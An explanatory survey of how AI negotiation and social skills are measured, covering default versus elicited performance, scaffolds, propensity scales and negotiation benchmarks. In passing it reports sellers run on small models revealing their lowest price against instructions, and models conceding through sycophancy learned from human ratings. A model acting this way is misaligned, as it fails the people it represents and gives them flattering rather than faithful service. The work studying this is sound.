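# What AI models can do and what they do by default in tests of social and negotiation skill

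## Why can one AI model negotiate well in one test and badly in another?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. People use them to answer questions and write code, and increasingly to deal with other people, such as by haggling over a price, arguing a case or comforting someone in distress. Researchers usually test these social skills by staging an encounter, giving the model a short instruction and scoring what it does, so the score depends on a good deal besides the model.

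How well a model negotiates can depend on the software around it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the end of 2025, a job-offer exercise from an American business school. With only the case materials, it did worse than trained business students. When the researchers added software that made it keep notes on the other side and plan its next move, the same model did about as well as the students.

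### How a model produces a reply

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the message.

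In a hypothetical negotiation, a buyer asks a model that is selling something, "Would you take $50?" The model has a 60% chance of accepting, a 30% chance of naming a higher price and a 10% chance of asking the buyer a question. A tester who runs the conversation once will see only one of these replies and may record it as what the model does.

Several things affect how likely a model is to give a particular reply. One is the system prompt, text that a business places ahead of the conversation and that the user often cannot see, which may tell the model whom it works for and how to behave. The conversation so far also matters, so a rude or generous opening by the buyer changes what follows. Another factor is a sampling setting called "temperature". When it is low, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. In *A Conceptual Framework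 for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) include temperature, tools, the limit on how much text a model may use and the exact model version among the background conditions of a test.

Training changes the model itself, and so the probabilities it starts from before anyone has typed a word.

### Where the usual manner comes from

In pre-training, the first of two broad phases of training, the model learns to continue documents of every kind, such as novels, news, code and forum arguments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting such text well requires some understanding of the people in it. In their example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after pre-training alone, completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To continue the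 story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know, which is also much of what negotiation requires.

Developers then post-train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, adjusting it so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely. Marks and his co-authors describe this as selecting and refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many the model can already write. They are unsure how complete this account is.

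Some of the Assistant's manner is deliberate. Anthropic states in *Persona selection model*, a short announcement of the same theory, that it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants Claude to have, the company asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests.

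Some of the poor negotiating may be a side effect of training. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models trained on their ratings can learn to go along with whatever the other person seems to believe or want. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation for why models concede too early in bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports behaviour of this kind in sellers run on the small models GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, which often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in the conversation, against their instructions.

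AI models commonly tend to accommodate the other side, but the strength of this tendency varies from model to model. In the same experiments, a seller run on GPT-4o-mini held its position more rigidly than the human negotiators did. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with students at the end of a negotiation course and took about 60% of what there was to divide.

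A model's default manner is one of many it can adopt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used short system prompts to have three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters. They recorded the models' internal activity during each performance and identified the main dimension along which the characters differed. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as consultants and evaluators, and the default Assistant sat almost at the sober end. Their results suggest that post-training steers a model to that region but only loosely keeps it there. For Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the default were strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive. Generosity helps when the task is to comfort someone, but it can cost the seller money in a house sale.

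Playing a hard-nosed merchant is easier than bargaining as well as one, and these experiments concern character, not bargaining results. Still, developers and users routinely change models' default behavior, and models are designed to allow this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains many defaults that a developer or user may override. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

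Further training can change a model's behavior more deeply than a prompt can. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to take on 11 characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), extra training made a small model more likely to reject poor proposals and to concede mainly on points of little value to its side.

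### A price to settle

To see what counts as negotiating well, suppose a seller won't accept less than $40 and a buyer won't pay more than $70. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they have $30 to divide.

What a party gets if the talks fail is its *walk-away value*. Negotiation teachers call the option behind it the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A party's *surplus* is whatever the deal gives it above that value. Zhu and colleagues use these standard definitions, where *u*ᵢ is what the deal is worth to party *i* and *b*ᵢ is that party's walk-away value:

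- surplus of party *i*: *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ
- total surplus, or "pie": *P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂
- share of party *i*: *p*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / *P*

At a price of $50, the seller's surplus is $50 − $40 = $10 and the buyer's is $70 − $50 = $20, so the seller gets a third of the $30 total. At $58, the seller gets $18, or 60%.

Suppose a model is told to sell an item for a good price, and it gets $50 on average over many conversations. The tester then tells it to prepare first by thinking about what the buyer might be able to pay, choosing an opening price and deciding when to lower it. With the same buyer, the model now averages $58. Either average could be reported as the model's negotiating skill.

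Someone who types a plain request will get $50. The $58 is evidence that the model can do better, which a tester who stopped at $50 would have missed. But $58 may not be the most it can get, since another instruction might bring $62. The wording of the instruction also matters, because if the tester had written "refuse anything under $58", much of the credit would belong to the tester. Whether a skill that appears only after prompting is really the model's own also depends on what counts as an ability, and philosophers disagree about that.

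### A job with two terms

In the price example, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. Most real negotiations have more than one term, so the total value to both sides combined can grow.

In an invented example, a job candidate and an employer negotiate salary and start date, and only the first year counts. The candidate's present job is worth $90,000 to her. She would like to start on 1 September, and each month earlier costs her $2,000. The employer values her work at $110,000 if she starts in September, plus $6,000 for each month earlier, back to 1 June. If the talks fail, the employer gets nothing.

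| Start | Salary | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Total | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| mid-July | $106,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 | $26,000 | 50% |
| 1 June | $112,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 | 50% |
| 1 June | $108,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $32,000 | 37.5% |

Moving the start from September to June costs the candidate $6,000 and brings the employer $18,000. That adds $12,000 to the total whatever the salary, so she should agree to June and the employer should pay her for it. Enlarging the total is called *value creation*. Taking a larger share of it is called *value claiming*, and here the salary determines each side's share. In the bottom row, the candidate claims badly but still gets more than she would from an even split of the September deal.

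The mid-July row is the outcome to watch for in tests of polite assistants, because meeting in the middle on the date looks fair but loses $6,000 that the two sides could have shared. The negotiators cannot see this table. Each knows only its own figures and has to ask questions or try offers to find out which term the other side cares about more.

### The terms for what a test finds

A model's *default output* is what it produces under ordinary settings and a plain task instruction, with no special effort to improve the result. The invented seller's $50 is an example. A *latent capability* is a skill that a model does not show by default but can show under some conditions that a tester can set up.

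*Elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, repeated sampling, further training or a scaffold. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is software around the model that adds steps such as notes, planning or tools. The *elicitation gap* is the model's score with the best elicitation method tried minus its default score. For the invented seller, the gap is $8, or about 27 percentage points of the surplus.

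*Propensity* is how a model tends to behave when it could behave in several ways. A model that can hold out for $58 but usually settles for $50 has a propensity to settle early.

Zhu and colleagues had two copies of each model negotiate the business school's job-offer exercise with each other, 20 times per condition, and measured the total surplus as a fraction of the most that the case allows. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 by default and 0.903 with the scaffold. The 23 pairs of trained students averaged 0.874, which is significantly higher than the model's default score but not significantly different from its score with the scaffold. GPT-5 was already close to the maximum by default, and its increase from 0.960 to 0.970 with the scaffold was too small to distinguish from chance.

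Extra instructions do not always help. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. In an interview beforehand, each employee could say how the model should bargain. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices paid. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, which accounted for nearly all of the difference.

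Habit and lack of skill can also sit side by side in one behaviour. Models often answer a vague request at once when they should ask what the user means. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) attributes this to a tendency left by post-training, because larger models have it too. Prompting made a model ask more often, yet its questions were no more efficient. So the prompt uncovered some willingness to ask, and the skill of asking well was still missing. (That paper uses "elicitation" for the questioning of users, a different sense from the one defined above.)

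### Who needs which figure

Someone who hands a task to an assistant gets its default performance, and may have no way of noticing that it is poor. In two of the four markets in Project Deal, people were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People still rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Project Deal compared two different models, but a gap of $8 between two ways of instructing one model would presumably be even harder to notice.

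A firm that delegates its purchasing to a model writes the system prompt and can pay for a scaffold, so it needs a score for the whole system it plans to run. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, lists what such a firm would want to measure: how often the model reaches a deal, how many rounds it takes, and how much of the possible surplus remains, before and after subtracting the cost of delay. The firm also needs consistent results, because an excellent result in only one run out of ten is of little use to it.

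For someone assessing risk, that one run may be the most important. Someone who wants to use a model for manipulation or fraud can try many prompts and keep whatever works. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore argues that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was good enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies this point to published research, arguing that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

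The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to test models with state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match both what misusers could manage and how the model is expected to be used. The code also treats a model's propensities as a source of risk separate from its capabilities, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An assessor therefore has to ask both how persuasive a model can be under determined prompting and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to persuade anyone.

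## What does it mean to say that a model has a skill it does not show?

The invented seller from the previous section got $50 on average after a plain instruction and $58 when the tester told it to prepare first. Most people would say that it could have got $58 all along. This is a claim about what would have happened under other conditions, because nobody saw it do so in the first set of conversations. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which conditions count.

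### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Cognitive scientists now apply the distinction to abilities of all kinds. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate it with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will misjudge some vases in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability.

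On this account, the seller is equally skilled at $50 and at $58, and the plain instruction is a poor condition for showing that skill. Harding and Sharadin likewise describe the gains from better prompts as coming from a change in how the capability is drawn out, with no change in the capability itself.

In a small study, models left out something they could produce when asked. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, such as a missed deadline or a quarrel, each once as a request for a short story and once as a request for practical advice. Each model answered every request five times, for 300 outputs in total. None of the outputs, even the stories, resolved the problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or some other cause with no mechanism behind it. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate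 is 0% to 1.2%. When asked outright for examples of such solutions, 30 times per model, GPT-5.2 Instant supplied them 25 times, Claude 26 times and Gemini 24 times.

Shigemura lists several limits. He classified all the outputs alone, and he used the models' public web interfaces, where he could not fix the exact version. He added the explicit requests later, without preregistering them, and never tried a story prompt that expressly allowed the supernatural. The result is also hard to apply to bargaining because the two halves of the study used different tasks. Listing miracles is easier than writing a good story that depends on one, just as listing hard-bargaining tactics is easier than using them on a stubborn buyer. So the study is decent evidence that models can have information that their ordinary output doesn't show, but much weaker evidence about hidden skill.

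The analogy with lighting also fails for some prompts. Better light lets Kevin see the vases without telling him which ones are fake. An instruction to think about what the buyer might pay works a bit like light, but "refuse anything under $58" nearly gives the model the answer. And while everyone knows what good lighting for a vase looks like, every conversation with a model has some prompt, and it isn't obvious which prompts reveal the model's competence accurately.

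### What people can do and what they will do

Personnel psychologists have measured a more practical version of the distinction. In 1960 the psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of a person's best performance from tests of their typical performance. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this to performance at work. According to *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007), the 1988 paper sets three conditions for *maximum performance*: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to sustain the effort. *Typical performance* is the average over a long period in which people are hardly aware of being watched and have not been told to do their best.

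Sackett and his colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' typical and maximum speed and accuracy in processing groceries. Supervisors' ratings were more closely related to maximum performance than to typical performance. Supervisors may mainly know how fast cashiers work when a supervisor is around.

They proposed motivation as the explanation, since it varies from person to person in ordinary work but is high for everyone under observation. Klehe and Anderson tested this on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. The maximum condition, about five minutes with the experimenter in the room, fell between two stretches of ordinary work. The students worked harder in those minutes and got more done. Their maximum performance correlated at .70 with their performance in the first ordinary stretch and at .56 with the second.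 A correlation of .56 means one measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other.

The predictors of success also changed. Scores on a knowledge test correlated at .33 and .25 with ordinary performance and at .50 with maximum performance. The correlation between performance and how far students directed their effort at the task fell from .59 and .55 to .41. That is still substantial, so even the maximum condition did not measure ability alone. Klehe and Anderson also saw signs that students searched a little less cleverly while observed, perhaps because they were nervous or distracted.

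The seller's $50 can be called its typical performance and its $58 something nearer its maximum, but the explanation for the students' gap doesn't apply to the model. The students' ordinary performance fell short largely because their effort dropped, but nothing suggests that a model accepting $50 is tired or bored. More likely, its training made an early concession the probable next message, and telling it to do its best might change very little.

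The warning against using one measure in place of the other does carry over. In the job-offer exercise that Zhu and colleagues ran, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.160 by default and by only 0.067 once both had the scaffold. Anyone who wanted to know how far apart the two models are would get very different answers from the two conditions. (The same goes for comparing models with people, who usually make an effort when a researcher is watching.)

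### Success if the model tried

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can get the right result on a task while doing something other than the task. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They therefore reject the idea, which they think most machine learning researchers take for granted, that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some conditions.

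Similarly, a seller instructed to refuse anything below $58 may do very well against a buyer who would pay $70. But it will lose the sale if the buyer can pay at most $55, even though any price between $40 and $55 would have left both sides better off. A seller that was really bargaining would lower its price. So a tester who suspects that a good result came from the prompt can change the buyer and check whether the seller still does well.

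Their own proposal is that a model has a capability when it would *reliably* succeed if it "tried". Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes. In their example, a program that picks every token at random would eventually write a brilliant negotiating message, but no one would credit it with negotiating skill. The condition that the model tries rules out coincidences, such as when a model told to output 57 happens to give the correct answer to a sum it isn't trying to work out.

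Harding and Sharadin put "trying" in quotation marks and take no position on whether models are agents. The word therefore needs a meaning that doesn't depend on a model wanting anything, and there are at least three candidates.

The simplest assumption is that a model tries to do whatever its instructions clearly ask for. On that assumption, the soft seller looks unskilled, since the tester asked for a good price and it got $50. But "a good price" is vague, and for an assistant trained to be considerate, a quick sale that pleases both sides may be a sensible way to carry out the request. If the seller gets a much higher price once the tester explains that only money counts, it was not trying for the most money before.

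Researchers could also judge whether a model is trying by its behaviour. A seller is trying for a high price if it keeps adjusting its moves to get one, for example by opening higher with a keen buyer and conceding more slowly to a hesitant one. A seller that drops $5 a round for everybody isn't trying in this sense, whatever instructions are in its prompt. Researchers could also look inside the model for a state that represents the goal and affects what it does next. Harding and Sharadin allow for this kind of evidence because they think a test of a capability can set conditions on a model's internal states as well as on its output.

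These readings can conflict. A seller might respond intelligently to every buyer and still end up at $50 each time, in which case it tried and $50 is about what it can do. The conditional account isn't enough to determine which reading is correct, but testers can use it to work out what they need to find out, which they can't do with either of the older distinctions.

Saying that a model has a skill also requires deciding what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, which together define a function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. Sampling settings, system prompts and scaffolds are then background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. They say this is a convention, and that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold may deserve to count as part of a new model. Further training changes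 the parameters, so by this convention it strictly produces a different model, which leaves open whether the training revealed a skill or created one.

### A character's skill

If post-training selects one character, the Assistant, as Marks and his co-authors argue, then strictly speaking the soft seller's $50 is the Assistant's score. The same model might get $60 playing a hard-nosed merchant and $43 playing a nervous teenager, and there would be no separate fact about how well the model itself bargains.

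The character view explains a good deal about why a model concedes early, but it seems to explain much less about why it misses a good trade. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers gave language models different personalities and found that the differences carried over into other tasks. But a model can write in the voice of a chess grandmaster and still lose, because the voice doesn't help it find good moves. In the job example from the previous section, someone has to work out that an earlier start matters more to the employer than a later one does to the candidate, and a different personality doesn't provide that skill. GPT-5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5 in the job-offer exercise, even though both play a helpful assistant by default. The comparison isn't clean, because developers train somewhat different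 assistants.

Romero and colleagues also raise a practical objection to measuring characters. Their example of a persona is a middle-aged head of a grocery store who bowls, likes spaghetti and often wears green. Describing models this way would take hundreds of properties, many of them redundant, so they prefer to measure a smaller number of general tendencies.

### Ability relative to a budget

A sceptic could stop looking for hidden ability altogether. The seller gets $50 with no elicitation and $58 with one preparation instruction. Suppose it gets $62 when the tester tries twenty instructions and keeps the best. On the sceptic's view, these three results, with the conditions that produced them, are all there is to know about what the seller can do. The argument about test configurations in *Frontier Lag* comes close to this view.

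It is a good rule to report the budget, meaning the prompting a tester used to bring out the skill. Anyone can check a statement that names the budget, and two testers with different results can see whether they disagree or just put in different amounts of effort. The budget has to describe what the prompts said as well as how many there were. Otherwise, a tester could give the model a script to follow and credit the model with the skill.

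The deflationist account of ability is incomplete. If a tester stops at $58 and someone else gets $62 from the same model the next day, we would naturally say that the first tester underestimated the model. The deflationist can only say that the second tester had a larger budget. A more serious problem is that a list of scores under stated budgets gives no basis for predicting how the model will do with the next buyer. People who test models nearly always want to predict how a model will do in a situation they have not tried, and for that they need to assume that something about the model stays the same across situations.

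### Two formulas

Psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, make that assumption explicit. They treat ability as a *latent* quantity, one that nobody observes directly and that they estimate from a pattern of successes and failures. In a standard model the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability.

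Firmness in bargaining doesn't behave like that. A seller with too little of it gives value away, and one with too much loses the deal. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, published in February, propose a second formula for such tendencies. Each task has a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and the chance of success is high only when the propensity θ lies between them:

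*P* = *A* · σ(*a*′(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*′(*b*ᵤ − θ))

The first σ factor penalises too little of the tendency and the second penalises too much. The term *a*′ = *a* + *e*^(1/*r*) − 1, where *r* is half the width of the band, makes the edges of the curve steeper when the band is narrow. The term *A* = 1 / σ(*a*′*r*)² raises the peak in the middle of the band to 100%. If no amount of the tendency is too much, *b*ᵤ goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability formula.

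In the seller's case, firmness runs from −3 (giving in to every request) to +3 (never moving at all). A sale counts as a success if the seller gets at least half of the surplus, and *a* is set to 1. The band runs from 0 to 2 with a patient buyer, but only from 0 to 1 with a buyer who has another seller waiting, because that buyer will leave sooner. These bands are invented, and the percentages follow from the formulas.

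| θ | Ability, difficulty 0 | Firmness, patient buyer | Firmness, buyer with an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 7% | under 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 100% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 57% | under 1% |
| 3 | 95% | 7% | under 1% |

A soft seller at −1 almost always fails with the patient buyer. An instruction that moves it to 1 makes it look like an expert, and one that moves it to 3 makes it as bad as before. Its bargaining ability need not have changed. In the last column, the firmness that was ideal for the patient buyer loses about half the sales, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a single best prompt.

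A low score could still come from a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues addressed this problem by writing multiple-choice questions so easy that a wrong answer should reflect a tendency. They wrote about 250 questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They gave the questions to twelve models, with no system prompt and with seven prompts that pushed the tendency to levels from −3 to +3, and then calculated the value of θ that best fitted the answers.

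The models' defaults differed widely. Without a prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. For most combinations of model and tendency, the level the researchers requested in the prompt correlated at 0.9 or more with the level they then measured. Exceptions included Nemo on introversion, where the correlation was only 0.12. So a model's default is usually a poor guide to the other levels it can reach when prompted. However, these were mostly small open models, along with GPT-4o and o1, and all are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

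Knowing the tendencies also helped slightly to predict results on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, either from the abilities each question demanded or from both abilities and tendencies. They scored the program by how often it ranked a success above a failure, where guessing gives 0.5. Across six existing benchmarks, adding tendencies improved the score by 0.019 when the program had not seen the benchmark before, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 when it had. They expect tendencies to matter more in social settings but leave that for later work, and firmness was not among the four tendencies they studied.

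The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 gets closer, with 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, among them agreeableness, altruism, cooperativeness and competitiveness. Each propensity has a written scale from −3 to +3. The soft seller fits level +1 of cooperativeness, labelled "Accommodating". In one example at that level, a salesperson who is one sale short of a quota shares a promising customer with a colleague, and both miss their bonuses. The battery treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate, so an agent can be high on both, as a player in a team sport is. A seller might therefore give in because it cares too much about the joint result or because it cares too little about its own, and either could explain the same $50.

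Romero and colleagues have not yet used these instruments to estimate any model's propensities. They had GPT-4o write the items and GPT-5.1 judge, without seeing the intended answer, what range of the tendency each item allowed. The two models agreed exactly on 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends of the range on 83.2%. For cooperativeness, the figures were 62.1% and 97.1%. These figures measure how consistently two language models apply the same rubric, and the team says there is no ground truth to check them against.

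The battery also has a gap in how it tests firmness. Each item tests only for too much accommodation or only for too little, so none has an acceptable range with failure on both sides, as the patient buyer's does. A tester could combine the two kinds of item, but the model would still be choosing once from three written options, whereas a seller has to hold its position over many messages while the buyer pushes back.

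## How is negotiation skill tested?

Most tests of bargaining stage a whole negotiation and score how it ends.

### The parts of a test

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a design with all the usual parts of a negotiation test. Two models get the same description of a situation, such as a landlord and a tenant negotiating a lease. Each also gets private instructions, which identify the side it represents and include a payoff table showing how many points that side would earn for each possible rent.

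A computer can use a payoff table to score the deal. The table also determines the type of negotiation. Rent is a *distributive* issue because one side's gain is the other's loss. On a *compatible* issue, both sides want the same thing, and the hard part is discovering this. A game is *integrative* if it has several issues that the sides weigh differently, as in the earlier job example.

The message protocol sets when each side speaks and what the other side sees. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, a model writes a private note and then a message on each turn, and the other model sees only the message. The talks end after ten rounds or when both sides use a fixed phrase to signal agreement. If any issue is still open, both get zero. Two models can announce a deal while their notes record different terms, so the researchers also compared the notes.

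One side can have an advantage because of how its role is worded or because it makes the first offer. The researchers had each model play both sides and go both first and second, then averaged the results to cancel out these advantages.

### What each score captures

Suppose two models each sell to the same buyer ten times. As in the earlier price example, the seller's walk-away value is $40 and the buyer will pay at most $70.

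| | Soft seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Price in those deals | $50 | $60 |
| Seller's share of the surplus in those deals | 33% | 67% |
| Seller's average surplus, counting failures as zero | $10 | $14 |
| Total surplus achieved, out of what was possible | 100% | 70% |
| Rounds per deal | 2 | 6 |
| Seller's average surplus if each round after the first costs 10% of what is left | $9.00 | $8.27 |

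The soft seller has the higher deal rate, but a model can raise its deal rate just by giving in. The firm seller gets a larger share of the surplus in completed deals, but this measure leaves out the three sales it lost. The firm seller is still ahead when those sales count as zero. The lost sales also cost the buyer money, and only the total surplus includes that loss. When the scoring also penalises delay, the soft seller comes out slightly ahead.

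Suppose the next buyer can pay only $35. A seller that closes at $35 keeps its perfect deal rate but loses $5. Some tests deliberately include cases like this, where no price works for both sides, and count any agreement as an error.

When price is the only issue, every deal between $40 and $70 produces the same total surplus of $30, so total surplus adds no information beyond the deal rate. It becomes informative when there are several issues and the two sides can trade one for another. A deal is *Pareto-optimal* if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the job example, starting in September at $100,000 is not Pareto-optimal, because starting in June at $112,000 would make each side $6,000 better off.

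Davidson and colleagues found that two measures ranked models differently when 2023 models negotiated with copies of themselves over one compatible issue. GPT-4 reached agreement in 58% of games and got 99% of the available points in those games. Claude 2 reached agreement more often, in 75% of games, but got only 61% of the points in them. With failures counted as zero, GPT-4 scored 0.57 and Claude 2 scored 0.46.

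### NegotiationArena and its re-run

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena, an open platform with three games: selling an object, dividing $100, and swapping two kinds of resources. Each ordered pair of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played each game 60 times. These models are long out of date, but the results are still useful for judging the measures.

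One measure was the win rate, the percentage of non-tied games that a model finished with more than its opponent. In the $100 game, a GPT-4 player told to be cunning and insulting won 82% of non-tied games. Its average payoff was still about $49, much the same as without those instructions, because some of its games collapsed and left both sides with nothing. Collapsed games counted as ties, so the win rate didn't reflect the main drawback of insulting an opponent.

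Results also depended on which role a model played. The object cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer, yet most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 bought at an average price of 41. Testing these models only as buyers would therefore have made them look more skilled than testing them only as sellers.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, December 2025) ran the same three games with six newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini. In the selling game, each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles, while Claude was a strong seller and a weak buyer. Buyers no longer had the advantage they had in 2024, at least when Claude and Gemini played against copies of themselves. Sellers did better unless the surplus was larger than about 50 units for Claude or 65 for Gemini.

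Ríos and colleagues also conclude that the newer models suffer from *anchoring*, meaning that the first number mentioned influences the outcome too much. Across 100 games, the rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers converted both prices into fractions of the surplus using the buyer's and seller's private values, which changed from game to game. Many sellers opened at 50 whatever their costs were. If final prices also tended to be near 50 for some unrelated reason, the conversion alone would produce a strong correlation. A better test would keep the private values fixed and change only the opening offer.

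### Six parties and 720 possible deals

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project. A developer proposes the project, another party funds it, and the others include environmentalists and a labour union. They negotiate five issues with three to five options each, so 720 deals are possible. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total that it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the funder. About 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition. After 24 turns of discussion, the developer makes a final proposal.

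Games of this kind are called *scoreable*. When GPT-4 played all six parties, the success rate ranged from 15% to 81%, depending on the reasoning steps requested in the prompt. Two teams at the University of Amsterdam later tried to reproduce the work, mostly with smaller and cheaper models.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, confirmed that larger models generally did better and that the smallest often failed because they could not follow the required format. They could not confirm that the game tests negotiation. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in nine of ten runs when it played the developer alone and made a final proposal without exchanging any messages, compared with eight of ten when all six parties talked.

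The game's description explains how this is possible. It is easy to guess that the Environmental League will oppose permanent ecological damage. The program accepts any deal that meets a party's minimum on that party's behalf, so the other parties never decide anything. There is also little to gain by improving an acceptable deal, because 62 of the 77 acceptable deals that García and colleagues counted were already Pareto-optimal. (They attribute the difference from the original count of about 55 to a bug.) Ten runs are too few to show that talking makes no difference, but their result is a serious problem for a test of skill at talking.

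The second team asked whether the game can at least rank models. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran three models 20 times on each version of the game:

| Game | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85% | 80% | 55% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 80% | 25% | 35% | 79% |
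| Game 2 | 30% | 40% | 15% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 80% | 0% | 55% | 83% |

The order of the models changes from row to row. The simple rule uses no language model. Each party in turn changes the proposed deal in its own favour until it reaches its minimum. The rule beat GPT-4o mini on every game. The team devised it after failing to reproduce the results of a similar rule in the original work. They also found errors in the scoring code. For example, the code counted an earlier proposal when the developer's final one was unreadable.

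Abdelnabi and colleagues had also told some parties to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. The 2026 team confirmed that a greedy party keeps a higher score for itself, and that the success rate falls when everyone is greedy, from 85% to 15% for Qwen. But adding a saboteur raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 55% to 90%, whereas GPT-4's had fallen from 81% to 63% in the original study. The increase is surprising, but less so if the developer hardly needs to listen to the other parties.

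### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models negotiate and one does badly, it is hard to tell whether it bargained poorly or faced a difficult opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which replaces the opponent with a program whose rules the tester knows completely. The model being tested haggles with this program over a single price.

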